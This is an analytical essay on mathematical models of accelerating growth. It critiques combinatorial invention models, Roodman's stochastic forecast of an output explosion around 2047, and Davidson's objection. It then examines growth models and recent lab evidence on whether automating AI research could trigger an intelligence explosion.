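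For output, Bellina and colleagues predict growth of about 3.5 percent for the year after 2018 and report that this agrees well with actual growth of about 3 percent. But their solution leaves out a factor of two. A hyperbola with B = 0.5 and 27.7 years left before the singularity grows by 1/(0.5 × 27.7), or 7.2 percent a year, which is more than twice the actual rate.

Pairing is also an implausible explanation of population growth. The formula counts every possible pair in the world, so if world population doubled, each person would on average have twice as many children. But the number of children a woman has doesn't depend on how many men live on another continent. The number of couples can't exceed half the population, so reproduction by couples leads to exponential growth. The formula also leaves out deaths, although falling death rates caused most of the acceleration. N² makes more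 sense in Kremer's model, where each person may invent something that everyone else can use.

### Continuous time and fixed steps

The simplest version of the TAP equation becomes, in continuous time,

dM/dt = 0.001·(2^M − 1)

Starting from ten things, the continuous-time solution reaches infinity after 1.41 units of time, where one unit is the length of a step in the earlier table. The step-by-step version has only 13 things after two steps, because people must wait until the next step to use a new thing as an ingredient. In continuous time they can use it at once, so ever more additions fit into ever shorter intervals.

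Shorter steps bring the two versions closer together. If each step is a tenth as long and the chance of success per step is a tenth as high, the total is about 34 after 1.7 units of time and over two million after 1.8. The total still never becomes infinite, because a finite number of things has a finite number of combinations.

Bellina and colleagues conclude that singularities come from the continuous approximation, whereas real systems are discrete. To illustrate this, they extend the Modis–Kurzweil list one milestone at a time and get the next ones in 2045 and 2065, the latter after their critical date of 2058. But each step in this calculation lasts until the next milestone, so the steps aren't of fixed length. The gap that begins in 1970 is 45 years, and each later gap is shorter by a factor of 1 + β, or 1.513. The gaps of 45, 30, 20, 13 years and so on add up to about 133 years, so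 the calculation still leads to a singularity, but a later one, with infinitely many milestones by about 2103.

The number of inventions can still reach infinity in finite time when they are counted in whole numbers. In the model by Steel and colleagues, inventions appear one at a time at random moments, and if none disappear, this happens with probability one. In one example that starts with ten inventions, it takes about 242 units of time on average, with a standard deviation of 12. If inventions can disappear, their number either reaches infinity in finite time or falls to zero.

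A minimum time before people can build on an invention rules out the infinity. Growth can still be enormous; the number at step 5 has 1,180 digits.

### What US patents show

Patents provide a more direct test of the mechanism, because the US Patent Office labels each one with codes for the technologies that make it new. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014) analysed patents from 1790 to 2010 and found that 77 percent have at least two codes. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one, but that share has since fallen to about 12 percent. New codes became much rarer after about 1870, but the number of patents kept growing. About 60 percent of patents introduce a combination of codes that no earlier patent had used.

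These findings support the idea that invention works by combination, but the growth of patents doesn't support a singularity. According to Bellina and colleagues, the total number of patents has grown exponentially, at a slower rate since about 1860, while the number of codes grew roughly linearly until 1980. The roughly 161,000 codes can form about 13 billion pairs, while US patents number only in the millions. This suggests that something other than a shortage of possible combinations limits invention, such as the time and money people have to try them. The TAP equation has no such limit, because it assumes that a fixed share of all possible combinations succeeds at each step. Cortês and colleagues mention a version limited by the number of inventors, but leave it for future work.

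To fit the patent data, Bellina and colleagues use the number of codes, C, in place of time:

dP/dC = e^(βC)

The number of patents, P, then grows exponentially with the number of codes. If codes increase linearly over time, patents grow exponentially, without a singularity. The paper presents this as the same mechanism as before, but it lacks the feedback that causes an explosion. In the TAP equation, new things become ingredients for later ones, whereas the codes in this model come from outside it and not from patents.

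Patent counts are an imperfect measure of invention because they give a small improvement the same weight as a breakthrough and change with the Patent Office's rules. A short stretch of data can also suggest a different curve than a longer one. *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, an early draft by Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), fitted a hyperbola to the total since about 1980 and found a critical date of 2027, with B at about 1.14. On that curve, the total would have grown by more than 12 percent a year in 2020. The exponential that Bellina and colleagues fitted to the data from 1900 to 2020 has no critical date.

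### When old inventions drop out of use

Solé, Amor and Valverde omit this fit from the published version, *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks* (2016), and say their model isn't meant to reproduce the patent series. They ask instead whether a singularity can occur if people gradually stop using old inventions.

In the model each new invention combines k earlier ones, and an invention becomes less likely to serve as an ingredient as it ages. Its age is the number of inventions made since, not the number of years. Suppose its usefulness falls as age^(−γ), with γ below 1. The usable stock then grows as N^(1−γ), where N is the total number of inventions, and the number of new inventions per year is proportional to

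N^(k(1−γ))

The model has a singularity if k(1 − γ) is above 1. For pairs, k is 2, so γ must be below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, growth is exponential, but nothing in the model makes that value especially likely.

If usefulness instead falls exponentially, as e^(−γ × age), there is no singularity for any γ above zero. The usable stock can't exceed 1/γ, which is 500,000 inventions in one example from Solé and colleagues. Near that limit, people make about the same number of inventions every year, so the total grows linearly. Older inventions fall into what the researchers call a "black hole" and no longer contribute to new ones. Early on, while nearly all inventions are still usable, growth is almost hyperbolic, so a hyperbola in past data can't show whether growth will explode or become linear.

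The result depends on measuring age in inventions. Suppose inventions dropped out after an average of T years instead, however many new ones had appeared. With pairs, the usable stock n would follow

dn/dt = μ·n² − n/T

where μ now stands for the success rate of pairs. The stock would still explode if it started above 1/(μT), just as extinction in the TAP equation fails to stop an explosion once there are enough things. Ageing prevents a singularity only if faster invention also makes old inventions obsolete faster. That is plausible if people can keep track of only so many inventions. It is less plausible for basic tools such as the needle, which is 60,000 years old and still in use. Youn and colleagues found that older codes haven't been used more often than newer ones, despite having had more time. This suggests some ageing, but doesn't show which form it takes.

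### Do the success probabilities explain anything?

The TAP equation can match many curves because its users choose the values of α_i. Keeping only the term for single things gives exponential growth, while keeping only the term for pairs gives B = 1 and the term for groups of three gives B = 2. If a modeller chooses the term to fit a known curve, the match shows only that combination could have caused the growth.

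Bellina and colleagues interpret α as the share of possible combinations that succeed, and estimate it at 0.670 for the Modis–Kurzweil list of milestones and 0.837 for Panov's. But a list in which each event is half as old as the one before gives β = 0.5 and α = 0.65, almost the value for the Modis–Kurzweil list, even if no event was a combination of earlier ones.

A stronger test would estimate the probabilities from other evidence before looking at the growth curve. Patent codes might allow this, since they record how often inventors combine two, three or more technologies. Researchers could estimate α₂, α₃ and so on from one period and use them to predict the number of patents in the next. The patent record suggests that constant values would fail this test, because the number of possible combinations has grown much faster than the number inventors use.

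## Roodman's model: random shocks and an explosion in 2047

Roodman added random shocks to the general equation and estimated its constants, with margins of error, from twelve thousand years of output figures. People who use combinatorial models, by contrast, mostly choose the chances of success to fit a known curve. In Roodman's preferred version, world output becomes infinite in 2047, give or take about 16 years. The paper dates from June 2020, when he worked for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He posted it on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026, but its data still end in 2019.

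Roodman calls his forecast an outside view because it relies on the long-run record and ignores the details of the present. Those details suggest a much less dramatic century, in which population growth will probably slow or stop, poorer countries will finish catching up with richer ones, and world output will end up growing by 2.5 percent a year or less. He doesn't claim the outside view should replace this slower forecast, but he thinks the conflict between the two is informative.

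### Why steady growth needs a special assumption

Behind the statistics is an economic model in which output depends on technology A, capital K, population P and people's skills H:

Y = A·K^0.3·P^0.3·H^0.3

Natural resources have the remaining exponent of 0.1, but Roodman holds them fixed, so they drop out. Each year people invest part of output in the other four inputs, including technology, and part of each input wears out or dies.

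Steady growth is almost impossible in such an economy. Capital can grow at a constant rate only if output grows equally fast, because otherwise investment keeps rising or falling relative to existing capital. Much the same is true of population and skills. If all three grow as fast as output, they account for nine-tenths of its growth. Technology must account for the last tenth, so it grows a tenth as fast as output. But research spending is a share of output, so it grows ten times as fast as technology. Technological growth would then accelerate, unless each 1 percent improvement in technology raised the spending needed to maintain its growth rate by 10 percent.

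Growth is steady only if the extra spending is exactly 10 percent. If it is less, growth can explode. Roodman calculated that it was about 4 percent, which is low enough for growth to explode. He used US research figures for 1930–2015, which Nicholas Bloom and colleagues had used to show that ideas are getting harder to find.

Under his general condition, leaving out some small terms, the economy is unstable if the sum of two numbers is above 1. The first is the total of the exponents of capital, population and skills, counting only those that grow through investment of output. The second is 1 divided by the percentage increase in research spending needed for each 1 percent improvement in technology. With all the inputs and Bloom's figures, the sum is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 1/4, or 1.15.

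An unstable economy can also shrink. Roodman simulated two economies with the same population but started one with 0.3 percent more technology, capital and skills. The richer one hardly grew for a long time and then exploded. In the poorer one, depreciation exceeded investment, and output dwindled towards zero.

Robert Solow's standard growth model avoids both outcomes because it assumes that labour and technology grow at constant rates set outside the model. Output settles into steady growth only because of this assumption.

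When the economy in Roodman's model explodes, all its inputs become infinite at the same moment. As that moment approaches, each input follows the general equation more and more closely. Roodman uses this to justify describing the whole world economy with one equation for output.

### Adding chance at every instant

Kremer's regression also used the general equation, but it treated chance inconsistently. Suppose that B is 1 and that an economy of size 100 normally grows by 10 percent in five years. Without a shock, it reaches 110 and, because it is larger, grows by 11 percent in the next five years. If good luck takes it to 120 instead, it then grows by 12 percent, so the early luck also raises later growth. A regression on ten-year growth leaves out this effect and treats the whole difference as one independent error. Its assumptions therefore can't hold for both five-year and ten-year intervals,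 and Kremer's intervals ranged from ten to 700,000 years.

Roodman's solution is to let shocks occur at every instant. In simplified form, his equation is

growth rate = s·Y^B + δ + random shocks

Here s and B mean the same as before, and δ is a constant rate of growth or, if negative, of depreciation. Growth over any interval combines all the tiny steps within it, so the same rule applies to a decade and to five thousand years. Early good luck compounds, which makes very large outputs more likely than ordinary regression errors would imply.

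Without shocks or depreciation, Y^(−B) falls steadily to zero, where output is infinite. Shocks make it fluctuate randomly as it trends downwards. Roodman chose the size of the shocks so that Y^(−B) follows a process used in financial economics, for which exact probability formulas exist. This choice requires shocks to grow in a fixed way as output grows, which he acknowledges may misrepresent how random history has been.

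He then estimates the constants by maximum likelihood. For any trial values of s, B, δ and the size of the shocks, the formulas give a probability distribution for output in 1700, starting from its actual level in 1600. The more probable the actual 1700 output is under this distribution, the better the trial values. The calculation for 1820 then starts from the actual output in 1700, and so on through the series. Roodman keeps the values that make the whole series most likely. A plague that lowers output for centuries counts as only one surprise, because the next forecast starts from the lower level. He gives the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones because they are so uncertain.

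Roodman compared the two methods by applying them to artificial histories generated from his own model with B set to 0.552. The regression's estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.136 and were on average 0.019 too high. His own method's estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05 and almost no bias. The test favours his method because his model produced the data, but it still shows how imprecise the regression can be.

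### The estimates

Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the output series. Each starts in either 1 million or 10,000 BCE, and after 1950 uses data from either every year or roughly one year in ten. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Series starts | Data after 1950 | B | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | Every year | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 (9) |
| 1 million BCE | Every ten years | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 (7) |
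| 10,000 BCE | Every year | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 (14) |
| 10,000 BCE | Every ten years | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 (8) |

He mildly prefers the last version because it avoids the most speculative population figures and the time before language, when ideas spread much more slowly. He uses ten-year data because booms and slumps tend to reverse within a few years. The model has no term for these reversals, so in annual data they can make large economies seem to grow more slowly than they do, which lowers the estimate of B.

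These are reasonable arguments, but switching from annual to ten-year data moves the explosion forward by 19 years in one pair of series and 26 in the other. The margin of 16 years around 2047 doesn't include the effect of this choice.

The preferred B of 0.55 is about half of Kremer's estimates for population, so growth accelerates less as the economy expands. It still implies, on Roodman's calculation, that a given amount of output devoted to research has produced roughly the same improvement in technology over the whole period.

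He also compared his model with one in which the growth rate does not tend to rise with output, and he could strongly reject that alternative based on the data. This is good evidence against a single constant growth rate since 10,000 BCE, but not against Hanson's sequence of constant rates, which Roodman did not test.

Uncertainty about ancient output makes little difference to the date. Roodman divided the output figures by a factor that falls from about 2.7 in 10,000 BCE to nearly 1 today, and got 2050. Multiplying them by the same factor gave 2043. The effect is small because the forecast starts from output in 2019, which is well known, and uses the early figures only to help estimate the constants. But this check assumes that all the early figures are wrong in the same direction, so it doesn't cover a mistake in a single figure, such as the disputed population of 5000 BCE.

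The forecast starting from 10,000 BCE is far less precise. In the preferred version, the median explosion year is 1527, but the standard error is more than 3,000 years. One of Roodman's simulated histories explodes by 3000 BCE, while others still haven't exploded by 5000 CE. When he starts in 1 million BCE and uses the annual modern data, 98 percent of histories never take off. He offers two explanations. Our ancestors may have been extremely lucky, and only people in a lucky history would be around to write about it. Alternatively, the model may leave out too much, including the Malthusian link between income and population.

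### What a probability of 10⁻⁶⁹ means

Starting from output in 2019, the preferred version of Roodman's model gives a probability of only about 10⁻⁶⁹ that output will never become infinite. Roodman had hoped that random shocks would make an explosion possible but not inevitable.

The probability is so small because the equation allows only two long-run outcomes, an explosion or a decline towards zero. Growth can't settle at 2 percent a year, and a drop in family size can't lower B. The economy would escape the explosion only if random shocks shrank it to about $69 million a year, the level below which depreciation outweighs growth. That is about a millionth of world output in 2019 and far below Roodman's estimate for 10,000 BCE. So 10⁻⁶⁹ is roughly the chance that the kind of shocks in the model would cause an almost total collapse.

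Even within the model, the probability's exponent is very uncertain. The other three versions give probabilities from about 10⁻⁴³ to 10⁻¹⁵³. The result also depends on the depreciation rate, whose standard error is nearly four times the estimate. Raising depreciation by two standard errors while holding the other constants fixed changes the probability to about 10⁻⁴⁷. With no depreciation, the probability would be exactly zero.

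Roodman explains in a note to his non-technical account that his simulations include the randomness of history and the imprecision of the estimates, but not uncertainty about the model's structure. That uncertainty matters far more. If there is a one in ten chance that the equation no longer describes the world economy, and no explosion would happen in that case, the chance of no explosion is one in ten. The 10⁻⁶⁹ adds nothing noticeable to it.

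### The model and growth since 1950

Without shocks and depreciation, the growth rate equals 1 divided by the product of B and the number of years left until the explosion, which gives about 6.5 percent for 2019 and 8.6 percent for 2026. In Roodman's series, which uses growth rates from the International Monetary Fund for recent years, output grew by 2.9 percent in 2019.

The gap had been developing for decades. The next table compares actual growth in each period with the middle of the range that the fitted constants imply, given output at the start of that period.

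| Period | Growth implied by the model (% a year) | Actual growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1960 | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| 1960–1970 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 1970–1980 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 1990–2000 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| 2000–2010 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| 2010–2019 | 6.4 | 3.6 |

The implied rate quadruples, while the actual rate ends lower than it began. Output in 2019 is still not far from the long-run curve, because unusually fast growth after the war offset the later shortfall. Population stayed close to von Foerster's curve in the 1980s for the same reason.

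The model's large shocks also make the gap harder to detect. By 2019, the fitted shocks have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points in a single year. With so much randomness, the slow growth of 2010–2019 falls in about the lowest quarter of possible outcomes, which isn't especially surprising. But actual growth since 1950 has been much steadier than that, which is evidence against the model. In Roodman's series, it was never below −0.7 percent or above 7.3 percent in any year.

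Roodman ran a stricter test by fitting the model only to data from before each date he predicted. Output in 1820 was higher than in 95 percent of the simulations that started in 1700, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. All four figures from 1990 to 2019 were low relative to the simulations. The model therefore underestimated growth during industrialisation and has overestimated it in recent decades, whereas if it were correct, high and low results would be mixed at random.

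Roodman's model gave an explosion date of 2031 with data up to 2000, and 2047 with data up to 2019. The wait from the last year of data to the explosion therefore shortened by only three years, from 31 to 28. With De Long's output series, which also ends in 2000, the date was 2022.

Under the model, growth should have accelerated sharply since 2019. Without shocks, output would be 68 percent larger in 2026 than in 2019. Output fell in 2020 because of the pandemic. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, by Roodman's colleague Davidson (2021), puts average growth since 1900 at about 3 percent a year. At that rate, output would grow only 23 percent in seven years.

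Such a shortfall would hardly move the date if the constants stayed the same, because the model's forecast depends on the size of the economy and not on its recent growth rate. Starting from an output 23 percent above the 2019 level, the median explosion would come in about 2051, and expected growth would jump immediately to around 7 percent a year. If the forecast were based on the growth rate instead, with B at 0.55, growth of 3 percent would put the explosion about 60 years away, in the late 2080s.

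Roodman also applied the model to other series, although he considers it less suitable for them. It projected an explosion in 2175 for world population, in 2065 for income per person in France, and in 2028 for income per person in the world, the last with a standard error of only five years. According to his theory, population, technology and output should all become infinite on the same date. The dates for world population and world income per person are 147 years apart, which suggests that one equation can't describe the growth of both.

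### Instability instead of infinity

Roodman does not expect infinite output. Any growth model runs into physical limits and delays near its critical date. He also points out that people in his model keep investing the same shares of output in the same things, however rich they become or however much damage they do, whereas real people would change their behaviour.

Roodman takes the projected explosion in 2047 as a sign of instability. In his simulation with resources that can run out, the same feedback produced both the boom and the collapse, and the boom came about a thousand years earlier than with a fixed stock of resources. He concludes that a model of long-run growth can hardly be both realistic and stable.

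One possible objection to the projected explosion is that US income per person has grown steadily, by an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820. Roodman replies that economists have no simple explanation for such steadiness. He says the most plausible source of constant growth is a steadily growing population, but US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s. He also notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, so the present one could be temporary, though he adds that nobody can be sure.

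The claim about instability is easier to defend than the date of 2047 because it doesn't depend on the exact value of B. But it assumes that higher output still increases every important input, including the number of people.

### Davidson's objection

Davidson rejects this assumption for the modern economy. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) examines whether world output could grow by more than 30 percent a year before 2100, a rate Roodman's curve would reach around 2041.

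Davidson sees two conflicting trends. World output has accelerated for ten thousand years. Its growth rate passed 0.03 percent in about 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent in about 1400 and 3 percent soon after 1900, so a simple extrapolation reaches 30 percent within decades. But in the richest countries, output per person has grown steadily at roughly 2 percent a year for about 150 years. He gives the steady trend more weight for the near future, because its data are newer and better, and the long acceleration more weight over longer periods.

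He attributes the change to the demographic transition, which he dates to around 1880 in the leading economies. After that, higher output no longer increased the population. Capital and technology kept growing through investment, but in his view they can't accelerate growth by themselves.

Roodman's own condition for instability largely supports this. The table shows the total for different sets of inputs that output can increase. The first column of totals uses the research difficulty from Roodman's simulation, and the second uses the difficulty he calculated from Bloom's figures. An economy is unstable if its total is above 1.

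| Inputs that output increases | 1.5% more research per 1% improvement | 4% more research per 1% improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, capital, skills and population | 1.57 | 1.15 |
| Technology, capital and skills | 1.27 | 0.85 |
| Technology and capital | 0.97 | 0.55 |

The economy is unstable in both columns when population is included. Without population, the result depends on how quickly research gets harder and on whether skills can keep growing when the number of people doesn't. The exponents are illustrative, and different values could move some totals across the threshold between stability and instability. Still, based on the more recent evidence on research productivity, the economy is stable once higher output no longer leads to more people.

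Davidson also answers Roodman's point that steady growth lacks an explanation. In his account, the number of researchers has grown exponentially for about 80 years, which has offset the rising amount of research needed for each further improvement. US population growth is a poor guide to this balance, because research can employ a growing share of the population for a long time, and ideas also come from other countries. But the balance can't last if the number of researchers stops growing quickly. Davidson's explanation therefore implies that income per person will grow more slowly as population growth slows, so he considers stagnation highly plausible too.

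Most economists expect growth to stay close to the steady trend. In the survey Davidson cites, the average forecast for growth in world output per person up to 2100 was 2.1 percent a year, and every expert thought it 90 percent likely that the rate would stay below 5 percent. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the survey gave the experts growth rates only for the twentieth century, and they rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10 on average.

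In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson argues that 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another acceleration, given how much growth rates rose over the previous ten thousand years. He considers faster growth this century plausible, mainly because AI systems that replaced workers and researchers could restore the broken feedback, but far from certain.

*How does David Roodman’s world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* similarly advises against using Roodman's model to predict when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive, because other methods use more relevant information. But it considers the model useful for answering people who dismiss a drastic change as unprecedented or inconsistent with history.

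## Models in which machines take the place of a growing population

Davidson disputes Roodman's projection of an explosion in 2047 mainly over whether higher output still leads to more researchers. Falling fertility broke that link, but machines that do research could restore it, since a richer society can buy more of them.

Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argues that the singularity was "cancelled" around that year, an idea he credits largely to a conversation with Paul Christiano. He says that money used to buy food, which supported more people, some of whom became researchers. Industry partly made up for the missing people with machinery, but "tractors can't invent things". AI would offer a new way to turn money into researchers. The machines wouldn't have to be much smarter than people, as long as more money bought more of them. Hyperbolic growth could then resume until it reached another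 bottleneck.

Alexander expects growth to stay roughly constant if population does, as in Kremer's simple model. If ideas get harder to find, growth slows instead. Machines that restored the feedback loop would then also have to offset this growing difficulty, so whether they would bring back accelerating growth depends on how fast research gets harder.

### Solomonoff's equation

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff had put a loop of this kind into equations decades earlier. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), the clock starts when machines can do the work of human computer scientists. C is the effective size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. R is annual spending on the machines:

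dC/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·C

The first equation adds machines at a rate that depends on spending and on how much computing each dollar buys. The second makes computers improve faster when more scientists work on them. Solomonoff assumed that the human community alone doubles computing power per dollar every four years, which puts A at (ln 2)/4, or 0.173. Combining the equations gives x = 1 + A(C² − 1)/(2R), and therefore

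dC/dt = A(C² − 1)/2 + R

Once C is large, the C² term dominates. The equation then becomes the general one with B = 1, as in Kremer's simple model, but with a community of scientists in place of the world's population. C reaches infinity in finite time for any R above zero.

R is measured against the human community. If R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to all human computer scientists. If R = 0.01, it takes a century of such spending. Solving the equation gives these waits, in years:

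| R | Until C doubles | Until C is ten times as large | Until C is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.8 | 11.0 |
| 0.01 | 15.1 | 20.2 | 21.4 |

Solomonoff published slightly longer waits of 4.62, 11.11 and 21.51 years, and Sandberg repeats them. Cutting spending by a factor of 100 makes the wait less than five times as long, because computing keeps getting cheaper.

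Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would have cost $100 billion. He expected forty years of falling prices to reduce the total to $100 million, so that spending $10 million a year would correspond to R = 0.1. He considered an infinite community "a bit high" but thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold within the 11 years.

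These calculations cover only what happens after machines reach the human level. Solomonoff's estimate of when they would reach it depended mostly on how long it would take to develop a general theory of problem solving, which he put at one to fifty years.

The model also makes research unusually easy by assuming that doubling the number of scientists always doubles the rate at which computers improve, no matter how good computers already are or how many people are working on the same problem. Solomonoff acknowledged that past improvement had relied on a series of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and that expecting more of them was partly a matter of faith.

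His equations can be changed so that each 1 percent improvement in computing raises the research needed for the next one by a fixed percentage. The community still explodes if that percentage is below 1. If it is exactly 1, the community grows exponentially, and if it is above 1, the community's growth rate falls.

In the model, cheaper computers provide more scientists, who make computers cheaper still. Spending stays constant, so economic growth is not part of this loop, though it is part of Alexander's.

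### Three conditions for an explosion

Later models give different conditions depending on which jobs the machines do. The conditions are easiest to compare using d, the research difficulty in Roodman's condition. After technology improves by 1 percent, research must increase by d percent to maintain technology's growth rate.

In the first case, machines do the research and people do everything else. Sandberg describes a model with a fixed population in which researchers use capital. It can reach a singularity if θ + β is above 1, where β measures how strongly research responds to capital and θ how strongly it responds to existing technology. This is equivalent to d being below 1. A 1 percent improvement in technology eventually raises output and the capital available for research by 1 percent, so growth accelerates only if research needs less than 1 percent more capital to keep technology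 growing at the same rate.

In the second case, machines also replace people in the rest of the economy. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, write output as

Y = A·K^β

where A is technology and K includes the machines that do people's work. The condition for accelerating growth has the same form as Roodman's:

β + 1/d > 1

A 1 percent rise in output funds machines that raise output by β percent and research that eventually raises it by 1/d percent. Growth is explosive if β and 1/d add up to more than 1. Erdil and Besiroglu take 1/d to be about 0.32 for the US economy, based on work on research productivity by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, so β must be above 0.68. With ordinary capital alone, β is about 0.3 in Roodman's illustration, and the total is only 0.62. If machines can do nearly all human work, β approaches 1. Land and other inputs that can't grow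 would then have to matter a great deal to prevent an explosion.

The third case needs no growth in output or in the number of chips. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* how researchers have adapted Jones's growth equation to AI software. The amount of machine research is the number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the software running on them, so software that is 1 percent more efficient provides 1 percent more researchers. Growth explodes if d is below 1 for software.

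| Work that machines do | Condition | Estimate of d | Explosion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research, but no other work | d below 1 | about 3, whole economy | No |
| Research and most other work | β + 1/d above 1 | about 3, whole economy | If β is above 0.68 |
| Software research on a fixed number of chips | d below 1 | 0.5 to 0.8, AI software | Yes |

The estimates for software come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's study of three areas of AI research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report the study's central results as "returns to research effort" (1/d) of 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if full automation left these values unchanged and nothing else slowed progress. They warn that the data are limited and the uncertainty is substantial.

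Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine the software loop with the economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Each loop can make up for weakness in the other. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. This result depends on that automation having already happened.

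Growth can satisfy one of these conditions and still be far from a singularity. In Erdil and Besiroglu's equations, the scale effect B is about 0.24 if β = 1 and doubling research effort doubles the improvement. At a growth rate of 3 percent a year, the critical date would then be about 140 years away, and it could be much earlier only if growth jumped first.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that enough computing to match a human brain would cost about $15,000 per machine worker. At that price, an economy that invested 20 percent of its output could build workers fast enough to grow by 30 percent a year, even if technology stopped improving. The calculation assumes that the software is as efficient as the brain and that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, a figure that is only a best guess.

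### Tasks that stay slow or human

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treat AI as the latest stage of a long process of automation. Their models can produce a singularity, as Erdil and Besiroglu explain, but they can also produce limited growth even when machines do almost everything. Essential tasks that are hard to improve hold back overall growth, which economists call a Baumol effect. If machines did 90 percent of the steps in a research project instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would go ten times faster, but making the machines better at their steps would not speed it up further.

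According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson estimated in a 2021 report that there was about a 30 percent chance of explosive growth this century if sufficiently advanced AI is developed. They see about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100, but advise against high confidence in that figure.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looked for early signs of a singularity in the wider economy. He reasoned that whether one occurs depends largely on how easily computing can substitute for other inputs. If a singularity were close, productivity growth should be accelerating and capital should be taking a rising share of income. He concluded from such tests that a singularity was not near. His data predate current AI systems, and a feedback loop confined to software research might not show up in national accounts until late.

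The most obvious bottleneck in AI research itself is computing power for experiments. Kremer's model doesn't include equipment for inventors, but AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. By one estimate, final training runs took 10 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and experiments took the rest. Chan and colleagues write that a software explosion appears impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It isn't clear that they must, since researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments.

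Training time is another limit, since a large training run can take three months or more. Delays ruled out an infinity in the combinatorial models, and Ord shows that they also rule out a singularity in AI growth unless the time needed to go round the feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. Developers might shorten the loop by improving an existing model instead of training a new one.

Models that count only the number of researchers may leave out how capable they are. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares gains in efficiency to "population growth for automated researchers", because greater efficiency lets the same chips run more of them. But if only the number mattered, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT models. The paper calls this implausible and treats the range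 of research tasks that AI can perform as a separate source of progress. Ord likewise notes that the usual equation describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. Solomonoff had a similar doubt but drew an optimistic conclusion. He thought a machine with n times the capacity would be far more than n times as productive, because its parts could share ideas more fully than people can.

### Measurements from AI laboratories

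Since 2025, researchers have had some evidence from laboratories where AI does part of the research. Chan and colleagues, several of whom work at AI companies, cite Anthropic's report that AI wrote over 80 percent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. In August 2026, AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision, up from about 1 percent earlier that year.

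These percentages don't show how much faster research became. If writing code took a quarter of researchers' time and AI reduced that to nothing, they would get a third more done. Reported speed-ups vary widely. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made them about four times as productive.

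Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use the higher figure to check whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stayed fixed. In terms of the general equation, this means a B above zero for AI software. Their condition multiplies three effects around the loop:

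return to research × research gained from capability × capability gained from software > 1

They estimate the first effect, again 1/d, at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For capability they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI benchmarks. Based on past models, they estimate that each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which makes the third effect 6.5. The product exceeds 1 if each additional point makes research at least 15 percent more productive.

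The best Claude model in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison scores 16 points higher than the one Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's effect on programmers' productivity was still in doubt. A fourfold speed-up over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. They therefore conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening. Reaching 15 percent per point would have required a more than ninefold speed-up.

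This result is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and the METR survey's range would imply only 2 to 4 percent per point. But if the return to research were 1.9, the top of the range that Chan and colleagues report, the threshold would fall to about 8 percent, and a 9 percent gain would exceed it. The 9 percent figure is also an average since early 2025, so it could understate the effect of the newest models. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

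So far there is less evidence of the wider loop that Alexander described, in which output is used to build machines that produce more output. The laboratories' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but outside investors still pay for much of their spending. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

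### Where the historical evidence runs out

These models assume, like the historical ones, that inventions are nonrival and that more researchers produce more inventions. History offers some support for both ideas, but Erdil and Besiroglu also give some weight to theories that treat institutions as the more fundamental cause of growth. If those theories are right, adding researchers might achieve less.

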